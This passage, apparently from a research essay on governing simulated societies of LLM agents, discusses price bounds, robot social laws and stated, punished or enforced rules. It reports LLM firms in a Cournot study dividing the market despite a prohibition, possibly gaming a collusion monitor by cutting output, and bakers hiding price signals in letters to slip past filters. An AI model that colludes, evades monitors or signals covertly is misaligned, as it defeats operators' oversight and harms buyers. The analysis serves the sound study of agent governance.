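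On the website tasks, the researchers built centralised groups from one strong and one weak model of the same family, and tried the strong model in each role. Groups did slightly better with the strong model as the workers and the weak one as orchestrator: 42 per cent against 37 for Anthropic's models, 23 against 18 for Google's and 21 against 19 for OpenAI's. With 100 tasks each, differences this small could be chance, though all three are in the same direction. If the result holds up, the agent that decides who does what need not be the most capable one.

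These findings may not carry over to a simulated society, because Kim and colleagues studied groups of at most nine agents that shared a goal and had a right answer to find. Ten rival bakers share no goal, and no orchestrator can check whether 2.95 is the correct price of a loaf. An orchestrator that set all ten prices would end the price war at once, but it would amount to a cartel. It would also make the street easier to control, since an operator who wanted bread at 2.50 would have to contact only one agent, but a mistaken order to that agent would reach all ten shops the same morning.

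## How bounds on actions change collective outcomes

A parameter bound limits a number that an agent may choose. It shrinks the agent's action space without changing how the agent reasons. An operator who wants bread to sell at 2.50 can use a parameter bound instead of having an orchestrator set the price. Suppose that, in the price war among the ten coded bakers, the simulator raises any price below 2.50 to 2.50. The bakers follow the same rule as before and undercut one another for ten days, and from day 11 they all charge 2.50.

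This outcome is easy to predict, because bakers who always undercut one another will stop at the price floor. Economists found a less obvious effect of bounds in markets whose traders choose their prices at random.

### Traders who bid at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, much of the press blamed trading programs. Shyam Sunder was sceptical, and designed a course on such programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that his students first traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and then wanted to compete against a program of his. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line program that picked its prices at random.

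The market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers can announce a bid, and sellers an ask, at any moment. When a bid is at least as high as an ask, the buyer and seller trade at whichever price was announced first. Each buyer knows what the good is worth to them (their value) and each seller knows what it costs them to supply, but nobody knows anyone else's value or cost.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared business students with two random trading programs in markets of twelve traders. Both programs pick whole-number prices between 1 and 200, with every permitted price equally likely. The unbounded program may bid more than the good is worth to it, or sell for less than its cost. The bounded program may not, so a buyer who values the good at 120 picks from 1 to 120, and a seller whose cost is 80 picks from 80 to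 200. Neither program learns or observes the other traders.

They measured success by allocative efficiency, the total gain from all trades as a share of the largest gain possible. When a buyer who values the good at 120 trades with a seller whose cost is 80, the gain is 40 whatever the price, because the price only determines how they divide it.

Gode and Sunder ran the markets under five patterns of supply and demand. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that the students and the bounded programs both reached efficiencies close to 99 per cent, while the unbounded programs reached no more than about 90 per cent. Both kinds of program pick prices at random, so the whole difference between them comes from the limit on their prices. The students could remember and plan, but this hardly increased the total gain. Gode and Sunder found the result so unlikely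 that they spent months looking for a bug in their software.

How badly unbounded traders do depends on who else is in the market. Suppose three buyers value a good at 160, 140 and 90, and three sellers can supply it at costs of 40, 60 and 110. The largest possible gain is 200, reached when the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers. Unbounded traders will all trade eventually, because any bid can meet any ask. The buyers' values then total 390 and the sellers' costs 210, so the gain is 180, an efficiency of 90 per cent. Now change the third buyer's value to 30 and the third seller's cost to 170. The largest possible gain is still 200, but if everyone trades the gain falls to 60, an efficiency of 30 per cent. Bounded traders would reach the full 200 in this second market, given enough time, because nobody can sell to the buyer at 30 or buy from the seller at 170 without making a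 loss.

### One buyer and one seller

An example with two traders shows the downside of the bound. Suppose the buyer draws a bid and the seller draws an ask, both uniformly from 0 to 200, and they trade if the bid is at least the ask. Either number is equally likely to be higher, so they trade half the time.

If the buyer values the good at 80 and the seller's cost is 120, each trade reduces total value by 40, and the loss without the bound averages 20 per meeting. The bound keeps the buyer from bidding above 80 and the seller from asking below 120, so they never trade.

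If the buyer values the good at 120 and the seller's cost is 80, a trade creates a gain of 40. Without the bound, they trade half the time. With it, the buyer bids between 0 and 120 and the seller asks between 80 and 200, so they can trade only if both numbers fall between 80 and 120. A third of bids and a third of asks do, so both do in one meeting out of nine. The bid is the higher number in half of those meetings, so the pair trades in one meeting out of 18, or about 5.6 per cent.

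The bound stops the harmful trade and delays the good one. The effect of the delay depends on how many times the traders can try again. The table gives the average change in total value when each pair can meet up to a set number of times but trade at most once.

| Meetings allowed | Buyer 120, seller 80, no bound | Buyer 120, seller 80, bound | Buyer 80, seller 120, no bound | Buyer 80, seller 120, bound |
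|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20.0 | +2.2 | −20.0 | 0 |
| 10 | +40.0 | +17.4 | −40.0 | 0 |
| 50 | +40.0 | +37.7 | −40.0 | 0 |

If the market closes after one meeting, the bound increases total value only when more than about 47 per cent of the pairs are harmful. This threshold falls to 36 per cent with ten meetings and 5 per cent with fifty. A designer who tests a bound in short runs may therefore reject one that would work well in long runs.

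Auctions with many traders also need more than one round of bids and asks to be highly efficient. According to Sunder, random traders who obey the bound achieve an expected efficiency of only 50 per cent if the auction ends after one round, but at least 81 per cent with further rounds, whatever the supply and demand.

Most of the possible gain from trade that is still unrealized after many rounds is lost through displacement, in which a buyer who values the good less gets it instead of a buyer who values it more. Suppose a seller has one item that costs nothing to supply and sells it to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at 200 and bids at random from 0 to 200. Many other buyers value it at 100 and bid at random from 0 to 100, so the highest of their bids will be close to 100. One of them therefore wins half the time, and half the possible gain is lost each time, so the average loss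 is 25 per cent.

No other value for the crowd produces a larger loss. If they value the item at 180, they win 90 per cent of the time but waste only 20 of the 200 with each win. If they value it at 20, they waste 180 with each win but win only 10 per cent of the time. The average loss is 9 per cent in both cases. Sunder gives 75 per cent as the lower limit on efficiency for an auction of this sort, and 81 per cent once sellers can make offers too. None of the traders weighs the size of a gain against the chance of getting it, but because higher bids win, the traders whose wins would waste the most win least often.

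### Limits that should make no difference

Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, note that "non-binding" price ceilings, which are above the price at which the market would otherwise settle, change the outcomes of laboratory markets with human traders. In the textbook theory of competition, such ceilings have no effect. The paper uses random traders to explain why they do.

The buyer at 120 and the seller at 80 show how this can happen. They always trade between 80 and 120, so a ceiling of 140 never rules out a price they could have agreed on. But it stops the seller from asking between 140 and 200. This raises the share of asks that fall between 80 and 120 from one third to two thirds, and the chance of a trade in each meeting from 5.6 to 11.1 per cent.

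Ladley reports that the random traders reproduced five of the seven effects that earlier researchers had observed in human markets. With human traders, a non-binding limit had no effect on prices if the experimenters introduced it after the market had settled, presumably because the traders had already learned what to expect. In a simulation, therefore, a generous limit set only to keep out absurd values can alter the results, and the same limit can have different effects on day 1 and day 100.

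### What the critics dispute

Gode and Sunder claimed that the bound also brings prices close to the theoretical equilibrium, the price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers will supply. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) that this depends on the shape of supply and demand. When the two are asymmetric, the average price among bounded random traders can be far from equilibrium.

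Suppose ten sellers can each supply one item at a cost of 60, and five buyers each value one at 160. In theory the price should be 60, because at any higher price the five sellers left without a customer would undercut the rest. Now let bounded random traders meet in pairs. A trade requires a bid and an ask between 60 and 160, and either may come first, so the average price is halfway, at 110. With ten buyers and five sellers, the theoretical price rises to 160, but the random traders still average 110, because they take no notice of how many competitors they have. (In a double auction the lowest of several asks gets the trade, which would bring the price nearer to theory, though the sellers would still almost always get more than 60.)

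This objection does not affect the efficiency result. In both versions of the example, the traders eventually make five trades that each create 100, so efficiency is 100 per cent whether the price is 60, 110 or 160. Their profits, however, depend heavily on the price. Cliff (2008) wrote in his lecture slides that he had proved Gode and Sunder's results to be artefactual, which seems fair for the prices but too strong for the efficiency. He and Bruten also found that the gap between the average price and the equilibrium can be predicted from the probabilities. An operator who knows the values and costs can therefore still forecast the average price by using the random rule instead of the textbook equilibrium.

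Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that prices do not converge at all with bounded random traders. In their simulation of 150 trading periods, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53, against 1.70 for human traders. The range of possible prices narrows during a period, as the keenest buyers and sellers finish trading, but widens again when the next begins. When Gjerstad and Shachat replaced the random traders with simple learners, which estimate from past bids and asks how likely an offer is to succeed, the median standard deviation fell to 1.74, almost the same as for humans.

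The no-loss bound made the total gain in one of these markets predictable to within a percentage point or two, but it did not make the next price predictable. Stable prices required agents that learn, so a designer who wants them cannot rely on the bound alone.

Gjerstad and Shachat also object to Gode and Sunder's description of the bound as market discipline, a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. They reply that a buyer's ability to pay can be checked, but not what the good is worth to the buyer. Enforcing the bound would mean interrogating buyers about their values, searching them for extra cash and confiscating it. They argue that the bound is part of the traders' own rationality, so it is wrong to say that the market produces efficient results without any rationality.

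The objection holds for real markets. In a simulation, however, the designer usually assigns the values and costs, so the program that runs the market can look them up and reject any bid that would make a loss. The comparison between the two kinds of random trader is sound whether the bound is attributed to the traders or to the market. But the objection applies again when agents have more freedom to choose their goals. If an LLM baker can decide that it prefers the mayor's friendship to a profit, the designer has no recorded value for what a sack of flour is worth to it, and so nothing on which to base the bound.

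The efficiency result does not hold in every market. *General Equilibrium Structure of Bargaining* gives it a mathematical basis, extends it to a larger class of markets, and identifies conditions under which it fails. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the 1993 simulations and traces their results to a detail of the market's procedure that earlier researchers had overlooked. A bound that produces efficient outcomes under one set of trading rules may therefore fail to do so under a very similar set.

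Unlike capable agents, random traders also cannot look for ways to exploit their freedom. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* describes markets of traders that learn. When the researchers removed a limit on the prices these traders could quote, prices became less stable and efficiency fell. Greater intelligence did not make up for the missing limit, which suggests that designers shouldn't remove a bound merely because they have made the agents more capable.

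### Social laws for robots

A no-loss bound prevents each trader from making trades that lose it money. Designers also need limits that protect agents from one another, and Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, developed a theory of such limits. Their department at Stanford had plans for a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. A single programmer could not reasonably control all of them, and robots that had to negotiate whenever their paths crossed might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed restricting the robots' actions in advance, as people do when they agree to drive on the right.

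In one formal model, a constraint pairs an action with a condition under which the action is forbidden. A social law is a set of constraints with at most one per action. The possible results of an action depend on the law as well as on the agent. For example, turning left at a junction can end in a completed turn or a crash, but suitable traffic laws rule out the crash.

The designer then lists the focal states, the situations an agent may start from or want to reach. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a plan that obeys the law and is certain to bring it to the second, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law that bans all movement prevents every collision but is not useful, because no agent can move to another focal state. Having no law usually fails too, because another agent can always block the way.

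The main example is a grid of n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. Robots move one square at a time and receive new destinations at random moments. Two robots collide if they occupy the same square.

The simplest law sends every robot around one fixed loop that passes through every square. All the robots move at the same pace, so they never collide, and each one eventually reaches every destination. But a robot that needs to reach the square just behind it has to go around the whole grid, which takes 999,999 steps on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid.

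Another law keeps the robots on a circuit but gives them a choice of route. Each robot travels from the bottom right of the grid to the top left by any shortest path, then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column. All the shortest paths have the same length, so a robot that set out earlier is always closer to the top left than one that set out later, and they can never share a square. Each robot can therefore choose a path through its own destination without knowing where the others are going. It reaches any destination within 4n steps, or 4,000 on the large grid.

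Their most elaborate law lays a network of one-way streets over the grid. Robots give way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and they may turn only a fixed number of times before leaving the streets. Inside each block enclosed by the streets, the robots follow a small version of the circuit.

| Law | Robots on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid | Must robots sense their neighbours? | Time to reach a goal 1,000 steps away |
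|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed loop | Under 1,000 | No | Up to about 1,000,000 |
| Circuit with a choice of path | Under 1,000 | No | Up to 4,000 |
| One-way streets | About 30 | Yes | A little over 3,000 |

With one-way streets, a robot uses almost the same energy on a long journey as it would alone on the grid, because it does most of its waiting with its engine off. This guarantee requires a much emptier grid, with the number of robots growing no faster than about the square root of n.

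These theorems assume an idealised warehouse where all robots move in step and obey the law. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, obeying a given law may not be rational for all of them. Still, the theorems show that restricting each agent's freedom can make all of them more successful, and that the amount of freedom a law removes doesn't reliably indicate how much safety it provides. All three laws prevent every collision, but the fixed loop leaves a robot no choices, while the other two let it plan its own route.

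### How hard a useful law is to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed their traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could find a useful law, given a list of the agents' states, their actions and the effects of those actions. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can therefore check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

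Prohibitions are hard to choose because they interact. In the proof, an agent has to pass through a chain of states, each with a few actions that might take it forward. Each action works only if the law forbids its opposite. One step may require the law to forbid left turns so that right turns are safe, while a later step may be easier if the law forbids right turns instead. With 20 pairs of opposites, there are about a million ways to choose which action in each pair to forbid, and with 40 pairs about a trillion.

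Shoham and Tennenholtz found that the search becomes manageable if only a limited number of actions can change any given state, the number of focal states is fixed, every plan passes through a predictable sequence of states, and every plan is short. The limit on actions does not help by itself, and dropping any one of the other three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. The search is also manageable if an agent consists of separate components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. A designer can apply this second result directly by building agents whose actions have separate effects.

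A designer needs to find a law only once, before the simulation starts, so a slow search may be acceptable. The method also requires a complete list of states and effects, which is a greater obstacle for LLM agents. A baker that can write letters has more possible states than anyone could list, and nobody knows in advance what a letter will do. Designers therefore have to propose a limit and test it by running the simulation, which gives much weaker assurance than a proof. If a limit fails in 1 per cent of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem.

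### Too loose, too tight, or on the wrong quantity

The random traders also show what happens when a designer sets a bound at the wrong level. Suppose the market lets each trader risk a loss up to a set limit, or requires each to make a minimum profit. If the loss limit is 20, a buyer who values the good at 120 can bid up to 140. The table shows how often each pair trades in a single meeting.

| Limit on each trader | Buyer 120, seller 80 (trade creates 40) | Buyer 80, seller 120 (trade destroys 40) |
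|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| May lose up to 60 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| May lose up to 20 | 16.3% | 0 |
| May not make a loss | 5.6% | 0 |
| Must make at least 10 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Must make at least 20 | 0 | 0 |

A permitted loss of 60 is too loose, because the harmful pair still trades in about one meeting out of six. A required profit of 20 is too tight, because the good pair has only 40 to divide. Both traders can then be satisfied only at a price of exactly 100, which two random draws will practically never produce. For these two pairs, letting each trader lose up to 20 works better than the no-loss rule, since it nearly triples the rate of good trades and still blocks the harmful ones. But a buyer at 90 and a seller at 110 would then sometimes trade at a combined loss of 20, so the best setting depends on which traders are in the market. A designer who doesn't know which traders those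 are may reasonably prefer the no-loss rule, which prevents every harmful trade whatever the values are.

Bounds that are too tight are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. The robots on the fixed loop never crash, so an operator who counted only collisions would think the law was perfect. Even the circuit can be too tight for a robot with several errands. If one destination is near the bottom left of the grid and another near the top right, no single shortest path passes through both, and the robot has to go round again. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) suggests choosing the useful law that imposes the fewest constraints, so that agents have the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change. This is a good principle when the designer has described the environment correctly, but if the description leaves out a danger, a constraint that seemed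 unnecessary may have been the only protection against it.

A bound can also be set at a sensible level but limit the wrong quantity, such as the buyer's cash. Suppose the buyer who values the good at 80 has 150 in cash, and the market checks only that buyers can pay. The chance of a harmful trade with the seller at 120 falls from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent. Even if the buyer has exactly 80, the chance is still 20 per cent, and the seller bears the whole loss because the cash limit does not protect sellers.

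Limits on single trades can become less effective when agents trade in more than one market. Sunder reports that efficiency declines when traders operate in several linked markets and hold stocks of goods between markets. This may be because a trader's gain or loss then depends on a series of trades, while the limit in each market applies only to trades made there.

The more actions an agent has, the more quantities the designer has to consider. The floor of 2.50 ends the price war among the coded bakers because they can change only the price. An LLM baker that also chose the size of its loaves could obey the floor and compete by baking bigger ones. Once the loaves were a quarter larger, each would cost 2.50 to make, and the bakers would be selling at cost again.

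## Rules stated to agents and limits enforced by the environment

The simulator enforced the price floor of 2.50 on the coded bakers by raising every lower price. LLM bakers can read, so a designer can also impose the floor on them as a stated rule or a punished rule. A stated rule is a line in their instructions telling them never to charge less than 2.50, with no penalty for ignoring it. A punished rule adds a program that checks prices each evening and fines any baker below the floor. Under either rule, a baker can still sell a loaf for 2.40, which the enforced limit makes impossible.

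### Three games of chess

Researchers on multi-agent systems drew these distinctions long before agents ran on language models. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, use the word "regimentation" for making a violation impossible, a term they take from Jones and Sergot (1993). (They call checking and punishing "enforcement", so what they mean by an enforced norm is a punished rule, not an enforced limit.)

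The main example is chess, where players' options depend on how the same rules are enforced. A chess program accepts only legal moves, so nobody can move a rook diagonally. If players can make any move, but an automatic referee detects and responds to every illegal one, a player might make an illegal move on purpose to distract the opponent or signal something. A human referee can miss illegal moves, so it also matters whether the opponent is honest, and somebody has to check the referee.

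A rule enforced by punishment needs at least two further rules, one for checking compliance and one for responding to violations. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with organ transplants in Spain. The basic rule forbids using racial data to allocate organs, a second requires inspectors to make random checks every two months, and a third requires the hospital to pay a fine if it broke the first. The inspectors might also neglect their duties, which would require more rules and more inspectors. Grossi and colleagues think one level of checking is enough in software, because the designer programs the checker to do exactly what is intended. This is reasonable for a program that compares a price with 2.50. If the designer uses a language model to judge whether a letter proposes a cartel, the model can make mistakes and may need checking itself.

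The environment can enforce a limit only if an agent's actions pass through it before they take effect. AMELI, a system for running simulated institutions, pairs each agent with a "governor" program that lets only permitted actions through. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) points out that such mechanisms prevent forbidden actions but do not force agents to perform obligatory ones. A simulator can reject a forbidden price of 2.40, but it can't make a baker open the shop at six by rejecting actions, so it would have to open the shop on the baker's behalf.

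### The arithmetic of punishment

A self-interested agent complies with a rule when the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain from breaking it. Suppose a baker gains 10 coins by breaking a rule, and the checker catches 20 per cent of breaches. The fine must then exceed 50 coins to deter the baker. A fine of 40 would cost the baker only 8 coins per breach on average, so breaking the rule would still pay.

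If the checker also wrongly fines 10 per cent of the bakers who obey, breaking the rule raises the chance of a fine by only 10 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 100 coins to deter them. A baker with only 30 coins cannot pay a fine of even 50, so the checker would have to catch more than a third of breaches to deter that baker, however large the official fine is.

This calculation assumes an agent that knows the chance of detection, values money and chooses whatever pays best on average. An LLM baker may do none of these things. Its instructions may not give the chance of detection, and it receives a fine as text, so its reaction may depend on the wording as well as the amount. It might obey a rule that carries no penalty because its developer trained it to follow instructions, or break a rule despite a ruinous penalty because it follows a recommendation in its own notes to use the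 strategy that led to the fine.

Grossi and colleagues raised a similar problem about software agents. People mostly dislike fines and prison, and even probation works as a warning, but a designer cannot assume that someone else's program will react the same way. A ban deters only an agent that needs to take part. Fornara and Colombetti, in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, argue that a system needs sanctions to become predictable enough for agents to deal with, because compliance cannot be taken for granted. But sanctions make a population more predictable only if the operator can predict how the agents will respond.

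### A market where firms choose quantities

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a rule that was only stated to LLM agents with one backed by penalties. They based the penalties on the inequality above and counted income lost during a suspension as part of the penalty.

The agents ran firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. The experiment copies one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. There are two firms and two products. Product A costs the first firm 40 per unit and the second firm 50, and the costs are reversed for product B.

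If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces, it makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both prices are then 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. Economists call this the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. The firms would earn more by dividing the market. If each made 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices would rise to 70 and each firm would earn 1,800 a round. Either could then earn another 200 by also selling 20 units of its rival's product, so the division lasts only if neither does.

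Each LLM firm had instructions to maximise its long-run profit. It saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes for itself, but could not message its rival. The environment capped each firm's output at 100 units a round. The researchers ran the market under three conditions.

With *no rule*, the firms received only these instructions. With *a rule in the prompt*, they also read a notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market by specialising, and restricting production to raise prices. The notice warned that somebody might be monitoring them, but nobody punished violations.

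In the third condition, *monitoring and sanctions*, a program checked each round for signs of collusion: simultaneous changes in output, unusually similar outputs, a product dominated by one firm, and a firm concentrating on one product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm by setting the firm's output to zero for several rounds. Every round, each firm received a notice with its own status, its rival's status, and advice to diversify.

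The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs. They scored each run from tier 0 to tier 4 by comparing the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product in one firm with their equilibrium levels. In equilibrium, 64 per cent of a firm's output is its cheaper product. The table converts the researchers' specialisation thresholds into this percentage, though a run could also reach a tier through concentration.

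| Tier | Share of a firm's output in one product | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | Up to 64% | 0 runs | 0 runs | 0 runs |
| 1, mild | 64–67% | 10 | 10 | 43 |
| 2, moderate | 67–74% | 16 | 18 | 25 |
| 3, strong | 74–84% | 19 | 22 | 17 |
| 4, severe | Over 84% | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Average tier | | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Monitoring and sanctions cut the severe cases from half of all runs to about one in eighteen. The average tier fell in all six pairings, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the sanctions had no effect. The rule in the prompt made little difference overall, but its effect varied by model. With the rule, the average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

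Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. Their evidence supports this only for one prohibition and three small models, all now more than a year old. The prohibition also told the firms to maximise their own profit, so a firm could use it to justify either obeying or breaking it. The comparison probably favours the sanctions, because the researchers chose them by testing several versions in trial runs but used a single fixed text for the prohibition.

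### Did the fines work, or the notices?

The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs with sanctions, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The fines always came with notices, so separating their effects would require runs with only notices and runs with only fines. The firms may have diversified to avoid losing money, or because every round they received an instruction to do so in a message about their own conduct.

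One published notice, from round 25 of a GPT-5 Mini run, suggests that fines alone did not always work. The firm had paid 3,028.20 in penalties, the latest of them 1,442 in round 11, and had no clean rounds. The total equals the sum of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of 1,442, so the firm had apparently earned the same profit in three fined rounds while the fine rose from 35 to 100 per cent of that profit.

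A firm that weighed the fines against its profits might also have kept dividing the market. Dividing the market completely is worth an extra 356 a round, or about 8,900 over 25 rounds. Three fines at the same rates would cost a firm earning 1,800 a round 3,780. Unless it expected more fines or a suspension, the firm would do better to continue and pay the fines.

The measure of collusion also has a problem, because specialising does not always harm buyers. In the study by Lin and colleagues, firms often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe collusion because 94 per cent of each firm's output is in one product. But the firms together make 85 units of each product, so the price is 57.50, lower than in equilibrium, and each firm earns slightly less than it would by competing.

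Conversely, a run can score tier 0 even though buyers pay more than they would if the firms had divided the market. This would happen if both firms kept the equilibrium split of 64 to 36 but cut the total output of each product from 73 units to 56. The price would rise to about 72, and each firm would earn 1,588.

The monitoring program used the same two measures as the final score, specialisation and concentration, so it is unsurprising that sanctions improved the score. The score cannot show whether firms moved to another form of collusion, a kind of gaming that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list among the study's limitations. Total profits fell from 79,829 with no rule to 66,815 with sanctions, but the second figure has fines deducted. A direct comparison of prices would be more informative.

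None of the three conditions made it impossible to divide the market. The simulator could enforce a limit by rejecting any plan that puts more than 70 per cent of a firm's output in one product. That would end the extreme specialisation in every run, whatever the model or prompt wording, but it would not stop both firms from producing less.

### A simulator that repairs plans

Most simulations already enforce some limits, at least by preventing agents from spending money they do not have. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online society, open to the public since August 2025, in which tens of thousands of LLM agents eat, sleep, study, work, make goods and trade. The platform rejects any action that would leave an agent with negative energy, food, health, money or stock. Some jobs also require specific qualifications.

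An agent that plans many steps ahead will run into these limits often, so Fan and colleagues added an action simulator that tests the plan before the agent carries it out. The simulator goes through the actions in order, tracks the agent's expected state, and applies the same checks as the platform. When a step would fail, it tries a simple repair, such as adding a meal, buying a missing ingredient or making a trade smaller. If that doesn't work, it looks for a solution in the agent's recent experience, and if repairs keep failing, the agent makes a new plan.

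Suppose an agent with 80 units of energy plans to catch two fish. Catching each fish uses 60 units, so the second attempt would fail with only 20 left. The platform lets only agents with third-tier housing or better catch fish, and an agent in third-tier housing recovers 40 units per hour of sleep. The simulator can therefore make the plan work by inserting one hour of sleep between the two catches.

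Fan and colleagues audited 10,149 plans made by 80 agents on four tasks, comparing each plan with the list of actions the simulator approved.

| Task | Plans changed | Median length of approved list, relative to plan | Original actions kept | Approved actions completed before a correction or new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make advanced goods and stay healthy | 97.1% | 3.13 times | 75.8% | 47.0% |
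| Gain wealth and education | 98.1% | 2.46 times | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Try many different actions | 90.6% | 1.59 times | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Make computer chips | 100% | 5.56 times | 40.3% | 36.6% |

Most of the added actions were travel, production, and recovery such as sleep. Fan and colleagues conclude that the simulator mainly fills in what the agent left out and preserves its intentions. This fits the first task well, where 95.2 per cent of the planned kinds of production, trade, study and work were preserved, compared with about 80 per cent on the other tasks.

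In the chip task, the agent chose the goal, but the simulator supplied most of the procedure. A typical plan of ten actions would become a list of about 56, with about four of the original ten kept. (This count is strict, because an order for six fish that becomes an order for four counts as lost.) Blocking actions only narrows what an agent may do, but repairing its plans also takes away some of its choice about how to do it. This may be an advantage for an operator, since the rules for simple repairs are easier to read than a language model's reasoning.

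The audit doesn't show that the simulator improved results, and neither do the experiments in which Fan and colleagues removed parts of the planner. The full planner divides a goal into parallel branches, such as health and trade, and breaks each branch into smaller tasks before listing actions. One reduced version had a single branch, and another kept the branches but didn't break them into smaller tasks. Each version ran with 80 agents.

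On the first task, agents with the full planner averaged an education score of 20.9, compared with 6.4 for agents with a single branch and 4.1 for agents without the smaller tasks. On the second, agents without the smaller tasks scored highest in education, at 158 compared with 125 for those with the full planner. On the third, agents without the smaller tasks tried only 42 different actions, while agents in the other two groups tried about 65. All three groups made about six chips per agent on the last task.

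Every version kept the simulator, so these differences reflect how the agents planned, not whether their plans were checked. The chip results raise the possibility that the simulator made up for differences between planners. The lists it approved were typically about 4 times as long as the plan in the single-branch version and 16 times as long in the version without smaller tasks, yet the two versions produced similar numbers of chips. Testing this would require running the same agents with the simulator switched off. A rejected action uses up no time or resources on the platform, so the simulator may help mainly by reducing how often agents have to replan.

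A designer could use the same mechanism for prohibitions, for example by deleting any step in which a baker charges less than 2.50. But checking a plan in advance cannot replace checking each action as it happens. In the chip task, agents abandoned or replaced their approved lists more than 90 per cent of the time, partly because other agents had since changed prices and supplies. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) similarly contrasts existing software, which checks a building's design against regulations once, before construction, with agents that make decisions every day and therefore need continuous checks.

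### Objections to enforced limits

Designers can rarely list every route to a forbidden result. For example, bakers who cannot lower their prices can bake bigger loaves instead, and firms that cannot specialise can cut production. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* says that enforcing limits on all actions is often difficult or impossible, and that researchers developed checking and punishment for this reason.

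One response is to list the actions agents may take instead of those they may not, as a chess program does. This blocks workarounds that nobody thought of, but Grossi and colleagues note that it is inflexible, because the designer has to know all the permitted moves beforehand. It also removes much of the reason for using LLM agents. Another response is to limit the result directly. In a simulated market, the environment calculates the price, so it can cap the price at 65 however the firms arrange their production. Punishment doesn't stop unforeseen workarounds if the checker looks only for known ones, as the Cournot study's program did when it checked for specialisation.

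Speech is especially hard to restrict. A filter can block letters that mention prices, but a baker who wants to propose 3.00 can write that a niece is turning three. A second language model could check the letters for hidden meanings, but the limit would then be only as reliable as that model's judgement. The designer can instead restrict the form of messages, for instance to flour orders with a quantity and a date, but bakers could still use those numbers as a code. In the Cournot market, the firms could not write to each other, and half the runs without a rule still ended in severe specialisation. Limiting what an agreement can achieve is probably more effective than trying to prevent one. If no baker can charge more than 2.60, even a secret cartel cannot raise the price of bread above that.

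The most serious objection is that a wrong limit blocks good actions, and the agents can do nothing about it. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Limits can also slow ordinary business. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that prevents the delivery of damaged parcels by having the courier wait while the recipient opens each one, which would require every recipient to be at home.

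Whether this objection is decisive depends on how much harm the limit prevents. Suppose ten bakers want to charge less than 2.50. Nine of them would each do 10 coins' worth of harm, and the tenth, who wants to give bread away after a flood, would do 60 coins' worth of good. An enforced limit prevents 90 coins' worth of harm and loses 60 of good, a net benefit of 30. A fine that the tenth baker is willing to pay does better if it deters more than three of the other nine. But if each harmful breach did 1,000 coins' worth of harm, the fine would have to deter all nine to beat the enforced limit. Enforced limits therefore make most sense for actions that are very harmful or impossible to undo, especially when nobody knows how the agents will respond to a fine. Grossi and colleagues likewise expect most institutions to make a few violations impossible and punish the rest.

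Enforced limits also hide information. If nobody can break a rule, an observer can't learn who is trustworthy by watching agents obey it, and the operator doesn't find out which rules the agents would break if they could. The operator can recover some of this information by having the simulator record the attempts it blocks. A hundred rejected attempts to give bread away in one week would be a good reason to review the price floor. The record becomes less useful as agents learn what the simulator rejects, because a baker who has stopped trying to charge 2.40 looks the same in it as one who never wanted to.

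## Populations that run for days and make their own rules

To learn which rules agents would break, an operator can leave the forbidden actions available and let the simulation run. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergence World* for 15 days with small societies of LLM agents that could also pass their own laws. The researchers work at Emergence AI, which built the simulation.

### Ten agents in a town

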